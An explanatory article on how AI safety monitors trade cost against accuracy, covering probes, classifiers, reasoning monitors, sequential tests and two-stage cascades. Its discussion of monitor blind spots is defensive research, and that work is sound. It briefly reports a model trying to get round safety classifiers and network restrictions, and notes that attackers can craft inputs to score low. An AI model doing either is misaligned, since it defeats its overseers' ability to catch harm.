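# Should AI safety monitors scale their reasoning effort with input difficulty?

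## What safety monitors do and what their thinking costs

A safety monitor reads an AI model's inputs, reasoning, actions or internal activity and scores them for harm. Companies run monitors because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When a monitor's score is high enough, the company can block the answer, hand the conversation to a weaker model or call in a human reviewer.

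The volume of queries makes monitoring expensive. People query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), and nearly all of those queries are harmless. Many of the stronger monitors are language models themselves, and some write out their reasoning before each verdict. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every interaction could double the cost if the monitor is about as capable as the model it watches. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches, even with smaller classifiers choosing which content the reasoning model sees.

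A safety monitor may not need to examine a request for a pasta recipe as closely as a question about growing a pathogen. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) argues that a monitor that uses a lot of compute wastes it on easy inputs, while one that uses little risks missing subtle cases. The paper proposes using more compute only when an input is hard to assess or when there is compute to spare. This works only if some measurement that takes little compute can identify the inputs that need closer examination.

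### Three kinds of monitor

The kind of monitor that uses the least compute is a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces for each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The model already computes its activations in order to answer, so the probe adds only this calculation.

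Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on Anthropic's jailbreak defences, put numbers on the saving. A probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, needs about 377 thousand arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. (The layer count and width behind the first figure differ from those that McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, list for the same model. Theirs would give about 667 thousand operations and a ratio of 12,000, which changes nobody's conclusion.)

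A trained classifier is a separate model, often a small language model, that developers tune on thousands of labelled examples. It reads the text of the request, the response or both, and returns a score or a one-word verdict. As OpenAI explains, the classifier has to infer the policy from the labels because it isn't given the written version, so developers have to retrain it when the rules change. It also has to process the text from scratch, which takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token and gives the 8 billion figure.

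A reasoning monitor reads the written policy along with the content, writes a chain of thought about how the policy applies, and then gives a verdict. Developers can change the rules by editing the policy. The monitor can also read the monitored model's own chain of thought, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found far more informative than actions and answers alone. However, it uses compute for every token it writes as well as every token it reads. A reasoning monitor may write a thousand tokens, while *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) counts four for an ordinary guard model, enough for a short verdict.

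The figures below come from applying the two-operations rule to a single 1,000-token exchange with a 27-billion-parameter model, which itself uses about 54 trillion operations to process the exchange. They leave out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones, but it adds little at this length.

| Monitor | Operations | Share of the monitored model's own cost |
|---|---|---|
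| Probe on all layers | 377 million | 0.0007% |
| 4-billion-parameter classifier, one-word verdict | 8 trillion | 15% |
| 27-billion-parameter monitor, one-word verdict | 54 trillion | 100% |
| The same monitor, writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 108 trillion | 200% |

Operation counts understate how long reasoning takes, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another. McKenzie and colleagues give that delay as a reason why chain-of-thought monitors are impractical in real time. Operation counts also overstate how much faster probes are than classifiers. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) measured 50 to 90 milliseconds for classifiers of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 4 milliseconds for a probe. The probe was perhaps twenty times faster, whereas the operation counts would suggest thousands of times.

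Those 4 milliseconds also assume that the probe shares the monitored model's computation. The same probe took 26 milliseconds when run separately. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) makes the same assumption, treating the activations as a by-product of generation while counting a full separate pass for a text monitor. That comparison is fair for a company monitoring its own model, but not for an outside party without access to the activations.

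Spending more on a monitor can improve accuracy somewhat, but not always. McKenzie and colleagues tested monitors on finding conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. When each monitor was allowed to flag 1% of the ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the serious ones and the best language model caught 55%. That gain is small next to a price gap of about six orders of magnitude, and neither monitor caught enough to be relied on alone. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat its reasoning monitor, and suggests training a dedicated classifier for the more complex risks.

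Companies already combine different kinds of monitors. OpenAI says it serves two of its GPT-5.6 models with activation classifiers that detect problems in sensitive domains and can stop an answer midway. It says other systems scan certain conversations and look for unsafe patterns across several of them.

### Error rates when harm is rare

Most monitors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a case is flagged. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Each threshold gives a pair of these rates, called the operating point, and lowering the threshold raises both. A recall figure means very little without its false positive rate, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall.

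The false positive rate depends on which harmless cases the testers chose. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature*, for example, Google's ShieldGemma classifier caught 80 to 95% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate when the harmless prompts were everyday instructions. When the testers used harmless prompts that sound dangerous instead, it caught 15 to 31% at the same false positive rate.

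How should an operator choose the threshold? Kramár and colleagues, whose monitor looks for people seeking help with cyberattacks, picked the one that minimises a weighted average of error rates:

Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on test set i and wᵢ is the weight the team gave it. Missed attacks got a weight of 5, false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks got 2, and false alarms on ordinary traffic got 50. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. This weighting makes sense because attacks are rare, so even a low false alarm rate on ordinary traffic can produce many false alarms for each attack caught.

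If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall raises 90 true alarms and misses 10 cases. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags the other 999,900, which are harmless.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |

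Even a 1% error rate leaves more than a hundred false alarms for every true one. The table is also optimistic because it holds recall at 90% in every row. Raising the threshold on a given monitor would reduce recall along with false alarms, so reaching the bottom row requires a better monitor, which extra compute might provide.

One harmful exchange in 10,000 is a plausible rate, at least for some kinds of harm. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company caught attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. It reported the same ceiling that September for monitoring that covered Mythos 5.1. Both figures cover misbehaviour by the model, not misuse by customers, and include only what the monitoring caught. The 0.05% in the bottom row is the share of production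 traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged for refusal, including true alarms.

The problem remains when harm is a hundred times more common. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service and calculated what share of its flags would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful. In three categories (social engineering, bullying, and recruiting people to move stolen money), the share was only 18 to 36%. In three others, the service flagged no harmless messages, but each category had fewer than 120 harmless English test cases, so the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3.2%. Showing that a monitor's false positive rate is below 0.05% would take several thousand harmless cases without a false flag, and few test sets are that large.

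The harm from a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when the biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable model, so every false alarm leaves a legitimate user with weaker help. If a flag only triggers a second, more careful check, the 10,000 false alarms matter much less, because they are 1% of the traffic. A second monitor that costs as much to run as the watched model would add about 1% to the bill if it checked only flagged requests, compared with 100% if it checked everything. McKenzie and colleagues therefore consider false positive rates of 20 to 40% reasonable for a first filter. Even a perfect second monitor would not catch the 10 missed cases, because only flagged requests reach it.

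### Difficulty, suspicion and stakes

An operator might use more compute on an input for three reasons: the low-compute check may be wrong about it (difficulty), the input is probably harmful (suspicion), or a mistake on it would do a lot of damage (stakes). Papers on monitoring do not always distinguish these reasons.

A prompt that McKenzie and colleagues wrote to test their probe illustrates difficulty. A user collected a food delivery through the emergency exit doors and asks whether this was very wrong. The probe classified the conversation as high-stakes, but changed its answer when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Nobody would suspect this user of anything, and the stakes are low. The probe, which uses little compute, misclassified a prompt that almost any language model would classify correctly.

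An input can also be suspicious without being difficult to judge. If someone asks outright for instructions to break into a company's database, the request is very probably harmful and isn't subtle, so a page of reasoning is unlikely to change the monitor's verdict.

Stakes can be high even when the other two are low. One of the standard cases for McKenzie and colleagues is a person asking a chatbot for medical or investment advice. The user is innocent and the topic is easy to recognise, but a bad answer could ruin someone. OpenAI escalates because of the stakes in biology and self-harm. Small classifiers decide whether content falls within the domain, and the reasoning monitor then reviews whatever does. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with their own first stage, which looks for jailbreak attempts instead of topics.

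A suspicion rule sends every exchange that scores above a threshold for further checking. A difficulty rule sends only those with middling scores, where the first check is inconclusive, and accepts that check's result when the score is high or low. Oldfield and colleagues' monitor, for example, stops computing as soon as the estimated probability of harm falls outside a range (τ, 1 − τ), with τ between 0 and 0.5.

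On real traffic, the difficulty and suspicion rules overlap more than their names suggest. If the scores are accurate probabilities, an exchange at 0.5 is as uncertain as possible, and in the million-exchange example it is also 5,000 times as likely to be harmful as the average exchange. The rules differ mainly at the highest scores, where a difficulty rule flags an exchange without a second look and a suspicion rule gives it one.

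Which conversations a probe should send on for closer review depends on how common harmful ones are. McKenzie and colleagues used a test set in which half the conversations were high-stakes, and found that sending on those nearest the median score worked more consistently than sending on the highest-scoring ones. The median is a reasonable guess at where the probe is least sure when the data is split evenly, but if only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the median exchange is plainly harmless. They say they would not recommend the rule for a deployed system.

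Under both rules, an exchange that the low-compute check confidently passes gets no second check, even though some of these exchanges contain harmful requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that at a 1% false positive rate, monitors catch harmful requests that a model would refuse anyway more often than those it would answer.

An operator therefore has four main policies to choose from. Uniform low effort runs only the cheap check on every exchange, and uniform high effort runs the reasoning monitor on every exchange. Escalation on suspicion and escalation on difficulty both start with the cheap check, then pass suspicious or difficult exchanges, respectively, to the reasoning monitor. The operator can adjust any of the four policies to the stakes by choosing which domains to monitor closely and how strict to make the threshold. If the cheap check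 costs c per exchange and the reasoning monitor costs C, either form of escalation costs c + pC per exchange on average, where p is the share of exchanges passed up. If the cheap check is a probe, c is close to zero, so the average cost is about pC.

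## Theory: when a further check is worth its cost

The formula c + pC gives the average cost of escalation, but not which exchanges deserve a second check or when a third would be worth running. Statisticians faced a similar problem in the Second World War when deciding how much military equipment to test before reaching a verdict. Some inspection schemes already took a second sample only if the first was inconclusive, according to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*. Abraham Wald went further and worked out how to decide after every observation whether to stop. He published this method, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945).

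### The sequential test, step by step

Suppose a monitor can run one check after another on the same exchange. The operator knows how often each result occurs in harmful exchanges and how often it occurs in harmless ones. Dividing the harmful frequency by the harmless one gives the likelihood ratio of that result. The operator also chooses two error rates: α, the false positive rate, and β, the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor may miss. The test then runs as follows:

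1. Start a running total at zero.
2. Run a check and add the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the total. Results that point to harm raise the total, and results that point away from it lower the total.
3. Flag the exchange if the total reaches ln((1−β)/α). Clear it if the total falls to ln(β/(1−α)). Otherwise, return to step 2.

The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) derive these boundaries. If the test flags an exchange only when the evidence is at least B times as likely under harm as under no harm, then the probability of flagging a harmful exchange, 1−β, is at least B times the probability of flagging a harmless one, α. B can therefore be at most (1−β)/α. The same argument with the two hypotheses swapped gives the lower boundary.

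With α = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the upper boundary is ln 950, or about 6.86, and the lower is about −3.0. Flagging takes much more evidence than clearing because the operator tolerates a much lower rate of false alarms than of misses. A harmful exchange ends at the upper boundary 95% of the time, so its average final total is 0.95 × 6.86 − 0.05 × 3.0, or about 6.36. The average for a harmless exchange is about −2.98. If checks are equally informative about both kinds, a harmful exchange needs about 2.1 times as many checks on average as a harmless one.

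If a check is right 80% of the time on both harmful and harmless exchanges, each "harmful" verdict adds ln 4, about 1.39, to the running total, and each "harmless" verdict subtracts the same amount. The test flags an exchange once the harmful verdicts lead by five and clears it once the harmless ones lead by three. On average it uses 5.0 checks on a harmless exchange and 8.1 on a harmful one. The ratio is 1.6 here, not 2.1, because the total moves in large steps and overshoots the lower boundary. A monitor that ran the same number of checks on every exchange would need 14 per exchange to meet both error limits. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the sequential monitor would run about 64% fewer checks.

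Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test with error rates at least as low as the sequential probability ratio test's needs at least as many checks on average. Surprisingly, this holds for harmful and harmless cases separately, so no such test can save checks on harmless exchanges by using more on harmful ones.

The boundaries don't depend on how common harm is, though. Reaching the upper boundary multiplies the odds of harm by 950, but if one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, an exchange that just reaches that boundary still has only about a 9% chance of being harmful.

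### Why a reasoning monitor doesn't fit the theorem

Wald's test assumes independent observations drawn from one of two known distributions, as *Testing randomness* (2019) explains. A reasoning monitor violates both assumptions.

Successive thoughts are not independent evidence. If a monitor misreads a request in its first sentence, the next ten sentences may build on the mistake, and adding up the log-likelihood ratios of all eleven would then count one error eleven times. In the 80% example, suppose every repeated check gave the same verdict as the first. The test would still stop after three or five checks with high apparent confidence, but it would have the same error rates as a single check, missing 20% of harmful exchanges and flagging 20% of harmless ones.

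Asking the same model for several separate chains of thought should help somewhat, but the model may make the same mistake in each. Repeated medical tests have the same problem. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains that the combined recall of two tests depends on how their results are correlated among people who have the disease. Suppose doctors run a test with 90% recall twice and count a positive result on either run. If the two results are independent, the second run catches nine-tenths of the cases the first missed, and recall rises to 99%. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, the second run catches less than half of those cases, and recall rises only to 94.5%.

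We also don't know the likelihoods, meaning how often a given line of reasoning appears for harmful and for harmless requests. "Harmful" itself covers many kinds of request with different distributions. For hypotheses that cover several distributions, statisticians have found only asymptotically optimal tests, according to *Almost optimal sequential tests of discrete composite hypotheses* (2012). Asymptotic optimality gives little assurance about how well a test will work in a monitor meant to stop after three checks.

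One remedy is to estimate the likelihood ratio from labelled examples. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) did this for monitors that score an AI agent after each action to predict whether its final answer will be wrong. It trained a simple classifier for each step on all the scores so far, so the scores don't have to be independent. A few hundred labelled runs were enough. It set the alarm threshold using the highest estimated ratio that each successful run reached, which limits the false alarm rate with high probability. Across six datasets, this method caught more failing runs than thresholds on the raw scores did.

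The advantage may not be large. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared that method with a single calibrated threshold on the raw score. Each approach caught more harmful output than the other on one of two safety datasets, and the single threshold raised its alarms earlier. The quality of the score made a bigger difference than the choice of method. On mathematics problems with a false alarm limit of about 30%, a verifier trained for the task caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while the answering model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra compute to measure, caught about half.

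Neither method has a lower boundary at which it would clear a run early. Each raises an alarm or keeps watching until the run ends, so every harmless run gets every check and the saving that Wald's test makes on harmless cases is lost. This is reasonable when the monitored model is an agent, because an agent that has behaved well for twenty steps can still do damage on the next one, whereas a batch of equipment doesn't change during inspection. Early clearing makes more sense for a finished exchange.

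### The value of another check

Wald's test starts from chosen error rates, but an operator may find it easier to start from costs. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) credits Ronald Howard with first putting a mathematical value on information, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald with extending the idea to computations. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the eventual decision, minus the computation's cost. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this to language models, which should stop thinking and act when no further computation has positive value.

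For a monitor, let p now stand for the probability that an exchange is harmful, given the checks so far. A missed harmful exchange costs M and a false alarm costs F. With no further checks, the operator should flag the exchange if p is above F/(F + M). Another check, with recall r, false positive rate f and cost C, can help in two ways:

- If the operator would otherwise pass the exchange, the check may catch harm. Its expected gain is prM − (1−p)fF.
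- If the operator would otherwise flag it, the check may prevent a false alarm. Its expected gain is (1−p)(1−f)F − p(1−r)M.

The check is worth running when the relevant gain exceeds C. Solving for p gives a lower and an upper limit, which Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, derive for medical tests:

lower limit = (fF + C) / (fF + rM)

upper limit = ((1−f)F − C) / ((1−f)F + (1−r)M)

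Suppose a check costs 1, a false alarm 100 and a missed harmful exchange 10,000, and the check has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Without the check, the operator should flag any exchange with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. The check is worth running when that chance is between 0.07% and 8.6%. Outside that range, the result usually cannot change the decision. A "harmful" verdict would raise a 0.01% chance only to 0.18%, so the operator would still pass the exchange. A "harmless" verdict would lower a 20% chance only to 2.6%, so the operator would still flag it.

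The range is nowhere near 50%, where the first monitor is least certain, because at these prices the operator should obviously flag an exchange with an even chance of being harmful. If a miss and a false alarm both cost 100, the range becomes 6% to 90%. A difficulty rule centred on 50%, like that of Oldfield and colleagues, therefore suits an operator who considers the two mistakes about equally bad. An operator who fears misses much more should escalate at far lower scores. (This assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, which is a lot to ask when harm is rare.)

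Judging each check by itself can also stop a monitor too early. At a 0.01% chance of harm, one "harmful" verdict is too weak to justify a flag, so a single check is no use by itself. Two independent "harmful" verdicts would raise the probability to 3%, which is enough. If each check cost 0.1 instead of 1, running one on every exchange and repeating it after a "harmful" verdict would gain about 0.46 per exchange on average. This is the basic case for a cascade, where the first check is useful because it shows where to run the second.

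The complete rule compares the expected loss from deciding now with the expected loss from continuing and making the best choices later. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, characterised the best solution to such problems. QuantEcon's online lecture *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* works through a case where either mistake carries a loss of 25 and each check adds 1.25. The best policy is to keep checking while the probability is between 0.256 and 0.794. If a check added 12.5 or more, it would never be worth running. The lecture also shows that this rule is equivalent to Wald's test, with the boundaries set by the losses instead of chosen error rates.

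### The arithmetic of a two-stage cascade

In the simplest cascade, the first monitor checks everything, the second checks only what the first flags, and the second monitor's verdict is final. An exchange ends up flagged only if both monitors flag it. If the first has recall r₁ and false positive rate f₁, and the second has r₂ and f₂ on the inputs it receives, then:

recall = r₁ × r₂

false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

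cost per exchange = c₁ + e × c₂

The last line is the earlier cost formula, with c₁ and c₂ for the two monitors and e for the share of exchanges escalated. If h is the share of exchanges that are harmful, e = h × r₁ + (1−h) × f₁.

Suppose the first monitor costs 1 unit per exchange, with 98% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and the second costs 50, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The cascade has 88.2% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, it escalates about 10% of traffic and costs 6 units per exchange. Running only the second monitor on everything would cost 50, with recall 1.8 points higher but ten times as many false alarms. Swapping the order of the monitors would leave the accuracy unchanged but raise the cost to about 50, because the expensive monitor would then run on every exchange.

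Harmless traffic determines nearly all of the cost. If harmful inputs became a hundred times more common in this example, the escalated share would rise only from 10.0% to 10.9%. *StepShield* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a cascade that monitors AI agents, in which fixed text patterns screen each step and a language model reviews the unclear steps. When the share of rogue runs rose from 1% to 20%, the escalated share rose from 25.1% to 26.9%. The cascade cost about 74% less than using the language model on every step.

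The steady escalation rate is good for the budget, but it is no evidence that the filter escalates the right steps. If the escalated share is a simple mix of the two kinds of run, the figures imply that the filter escalated steps from rogue runs only about nine percentage points more often than steps from ordinary runs. This does not prove that the filter is poor, because rogue runs contain many harmless steps and the patterns may have decided some blatant cases without escalating them.

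Multiplying the rates also requires measuring the second monitor on the inputs it will receive. Its 5% false positive rate might come from ordinary harmless exchanges, but in a cascade the only harmless exchanges it receives are those the first monitor wrongly flagged. When two tests tend to make the same mistakes, a covariance term must be added to the product, as *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* shows for tests on sheep. In the example above, a correlation of 0.1 between the monitors' false alarms would raise the combined rate from 0.5% to about 1.15%. The same correlation among harmful exchanges would raise recall by less than half a percentage point. An operator should therefore test the second monitor on exchanges that the first has flagged.

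### What the second stage cannot catch

The second monitor checks only the exchanges that the first one flags, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the first monitor's, which is 98% in the example. The second monitor can also miss harmful exchanges. Of every 100, the first monitor misses 2 and the second wrongly clears almost 10 of the remaining 98.

A second stage improves recall indirectly, by removing false alarms so that the operator can set a lower threshold for the first. Suppose the first monitor's scores follow bell curves of equal width for harmful and harmless exchanges. To meet the 0.5% false positive rate by itself, it would need a threshold so high that it caught only 78% of harmful exchanges. With the second monitor behind it, the operator can lower the threshold until the first monitor flags 10% of harmless exchanges, and the cascade catches 88% of harmful ones.

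Lowering the threshold further helps much less. At a 20% first-stage false positive rate, the cascade would catch 89% of harmful exchanges, but the cost would rise from 6 to 11 and false alarms would double. Even the 89% may be optimistic, because the newly escalated cases scored lower on the first monitor than those already escalated, and they may also be harder for the second to classify.

Errors that the first stage misses are also hard to see. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a cascade in which a small model solved mathematics problems and a verifier decided which answers to replace with those of a stronger model. By the verifier's judgments, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong, but comparison with the correct solutions showed that between 14% and 32% were wrong as the researchers retrained the small model. On a harder set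 of problems, a stronger verifier accepted only about 5% of the wrong answers, but it escalated 46% of all answers even though only 39% were wrong.

Unlike mathematics problems, real traffic has no answer key for checking a safety monitor's verdicts. In the cascade above, about 900,000 of every million exchanges pass the first monitor, and two of those are harmful. A reviewer who sampled the passed exchanges at random would read about 450,000 for each miss found. Sending known harmful examples through the system and counting how many pass the first monitor is far more practical.

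### Escalating the uncertain middle

A cascade can instead follow a difficulty rule, like the one in Oldfield and colleagues' truncated polynomial classifier, and send only inputs with scores in the middle band to the second monitor. According to Fanshawe and colleagues, doctors know a version of this rule as "believe the extreme". Anthropic's auto mode for its coding agent Claude Code uses one-sided escalation instead.

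A middle band can extend below the score at which the first monitor would normally flag an input. The second monitor can then flag inputs that the first would have passed, as well as clear inputs that it would have flagged. The table compares five policies using the same two monitors, under the bell-curve assumption and the further assumption that the second monitor is equally accurate at every first-stage score.

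| Policy | Recall | False positive rate | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone, flagging 1% of harmless traffic | 84% | 1% | 1 |
| Second monitor reviews only those flags | 76% | 0.05% | 1.5 |
| Second monitor reviews everything above a lower threshold (10% of harmless traffic) | 88% | 0.5% | 6 |
| Middle band: the same lower threshold, but the highest scores (0.1% of harmless traffic) are flagged at once | 94% | 0.6% | 6 |
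| Second monitor on everything | 90% | 5% | 50 |

Reviewing only the first monitor's ordinary flags lowers recall from 84% to 76%, because the second monitor can remove correct flags but cannot add any. Reviewing the middle band raises recall to 94%. This gains 12 points by catching harmful exchanges that the first monitor would have passed, and loses 2.5 points when the second monitor clears correct flags.

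Most of the difference comes from the lower threshold, which a one-sided cascade can also use. In the table, both the 88% and the 94% policies send the second monitor the exchanges that a stricter first monitor would have passed. The middle band's remaining 6-point advantage comes from not letting the second monitor clear the highest-scoring exchanges. That advantage is probably smaller in practice, because a capable reasoning monitor is unlikely to miss one in ten blatant cases. The upper threshold also saves almost no compute, since so few exchanges score that high.

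Flagging the highest scores without a second check produces about 1,000 false alarms per million exchanges. That may be acceptable if a flag sends the exchange to a human reviewer, but less so if it blocks a customer. An operator worried mainly about misses could instead run the second monitor on everything the first clears. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes both approaches, confirming positive results and confirming negative ones. With these two monitors, rechecking the negatives would raise recall to 99.8%, but it would cost 46 per exchange and flag 14.5% of harmless traffic. Because harm is rare, nearly all the exchanges it rechecked would be harmless.

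The 2% of harmful exchanges that score below the middle band's lower threshold still never get a further check. That share could be much larger if attackers choose their inputs to score low, which is one reason to escalate some exchanges at random.

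## Experiments on models that vary their own computation

The cascades above combine separate monitors, but a single model can also use more computation on some inputs than on others. Researchers have built such models since at least 2016, mostly to save time on tasks like image recognition, translation and mathematics. Their experiments test whether a model can tell which inputs need more work and whether the extra work improves its answers, both of which must be true of an adaptive monitor.

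### Learning when to stop

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes a network that repeats its calculation a variable number of times before answering. Each step produces a provisional answer and a halting value between 0 and 1, and the network stops once the sum of the halting values reaches about 1. For example, if the values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, it stops after the third step. The method then reduces the last value to 0.3 so that the three add up to 1, and uses them as weights to average the three provisional answers.

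During training, Graves added a charge for computation to the usual penalty for errors:

loss = error + τ × ponder cost

The ponder cost is the number of steps plus the last weight (3.3 in this example), and τ sets the price of a step.

In one test, the network had to determine whether a list of up to 64 digits contained an odd number of ones. Without adaptive computation, it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With adaptive computation and a low enough τ, the average error fell below 5%, and the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of digits. On a sorting task, the error fell from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks used about nine times as much computation. Graves had to choose τ by hand, and the results were quite sensitive to it.

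The penalty also has to measure the computation the network actually uses. When Graves instead penalized the expected number of steps, training produced networks that put nearly all the weight on the first step but kept running. Their final outputs were so large that they dominated the weighted average despite their small weights.

Graves also trained networks to predict the next character in Wikipedia pages. Extra steps barely improved the predictions. The networks used more steps at spaces and full stops, but no extra steps on random ID numbers, even though their predictions there were very uncertain. More computation can't help predict a random number. Similarly, a monitor may be very uncertain about a request that is harmless from a nurse and dangerous from someone else, but if the text doesn't reveal who is asking, a longer chain of thought won't help. A monitor that scaled its reasoning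 with uncertainty alone would waste compute on such cases.

*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) redefined the halting value as the probability of stopping at the current step if the network has not already stopped. The values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 now give a 20% chance of stopping after one step, a 40% chance of stopping after two (0.8 × 0.5) and a 24% chance of stopping after three (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6), with a 16% chance of continuing. The network returns the answer from the step where it stops, not an average. Training minimises the expected error over all possible stopping points, plus a penalty for stopping probabilities that differ from a preset distribution.

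The change helped most on problems harder than those in training. Banino and colleagues trained networks on the odd-or-even task with up to 48 digits and tested them on 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate and raised its average number of steps from about three to about five, while Graves's method did no better than guessing.

Learned halting is still hard to train. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tested a PonderNet-style halting rule as a baseline on binary addition. Results varied a lot between training runs, and the rule often ended up stopping at nearly the same point each time. A version trained by reinforcement learning was more accurate and more stable.

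### Early exits

An early-exit network uses a simpler rule. It has small classifiers attached to some of its intermediate layers, and it stops at the first one whose answer looks confident enough. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, measured confidence by entropy, which is zero when a classifier puts all its probability on one answer and grows as the probability spreads out:

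entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Their network for reading handwritten digits stops at its first exit if the entropy is below 0.025. Suppose the classifier there gives an image a 99.8% chance of being a 7 and a 0.2% chance of being a 1. The entropy is about 0.002 + 0.012 = 0.014, so the network outputs "7" and stops. If the chances are 99% and 1%, the entropy is 0.056, and the image goes through the remaining layers. When only two digits are plausible, the network stops early only if the classifier gives one of them a probability of at least about 99.6%.

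This strict rule still let 94.3% of the images exit early. Average time on an ordinary processor fell from 3.37 to 0.62 milliseconds, and accuracy was essentially unchanged (99.25%, against 99.20% for the original network). By the cascade formula c + pC, the 5.6% of images that continued added about 0.19 milliseconds to the average, which leaves about 0.43 for the first exit. The saving was smaller on a harder task, classifying small colour photographs with exits added to a much deeper network. In that test, 45% of the images ran through every layer, the speedup was 1.9 times, and accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%.

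Entropy would be a poor exit rule for most safety monitors, for the same reason as a difficulty rule centred on 50%. If the only answers are "harmful" and "harmless", a monitor that stops when entropy falls below 0.025 clears any exchange with less than about a 0.4% chance of harm and flags any with more than about 99.6%. When misses are much worse than false alarms, some of the exchanges it clears are worth checking again.

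In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) extended early exits to text generation, letting a model stop at a different layer for each token. One of their confidence measures is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens. They start with a very strict exit threshold and lower it in small steps. At each step, they run a statistical test on sample prompts to check that the text stays close enough to what the full model would write, and they keep the last threshold that passes. With 95% confidence, the average difference from the full model is no larger than a tolerance δ that the developer chooses.

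On news summaries, with a tolerance of 0.05 on lost quality, an eight-layer model used an average of 1.73 layers per token and ran about 3.5 times faster, but it used about twice as many operations. Computing next-token probabilities after every layer to measure confidence took more arithmetic than skipping layers saved, although the hardware could do much of it in parallel. A small trained classifier could measure confidence with much less computation. With it, the model used 2.3 layers per token, ran about twice as fast and needed about 20% fewer operations. A monitor's difficulty signal also takes computation, which an operator should include in c.

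### Matching reasoning to difficulty

A language model can also use more computation by writing a longer chain of thought or by attempting the same problem several times. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how best to use the extra computation when a version of Google's PaLM 2 attempts competition mathematics problems. They sorted 500 problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. For each level, they found the best strategy on half of the problems and tested it on the other half.

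One strategy, independent sampling, generates many complete answers and picks the one that a verifier (a model trained to score solutions) rates highest. Another, beam search, scores partial solutions as the model writes them and continues only the most promising. On the two easiest difficulty levels, beam search became less accurate as its compute budget grew, probably because it found solutions that the verifier overrated. On the third and fourth levels, it beat independent sampling. No strategy made much progress on the hardest level. Matching the strategy to the difficulty gave about the same accuracy with 16 attempts as independent sampling did with 64.

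These savings don't count the compute used to measure difficulty. Sorting each problem by difficulty took 2,048 attempts, 128 times the 16 used to solve it. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a system could reuse some of those attempts in solving the problem. They also found that, at small compute budgets, sorting problems by the verifier's average score worked nearly as well as sorting them by the correct answers. That's encouraging for monitoring, where no answer key exists, but those scores also came from 2,048 attempts per problem.

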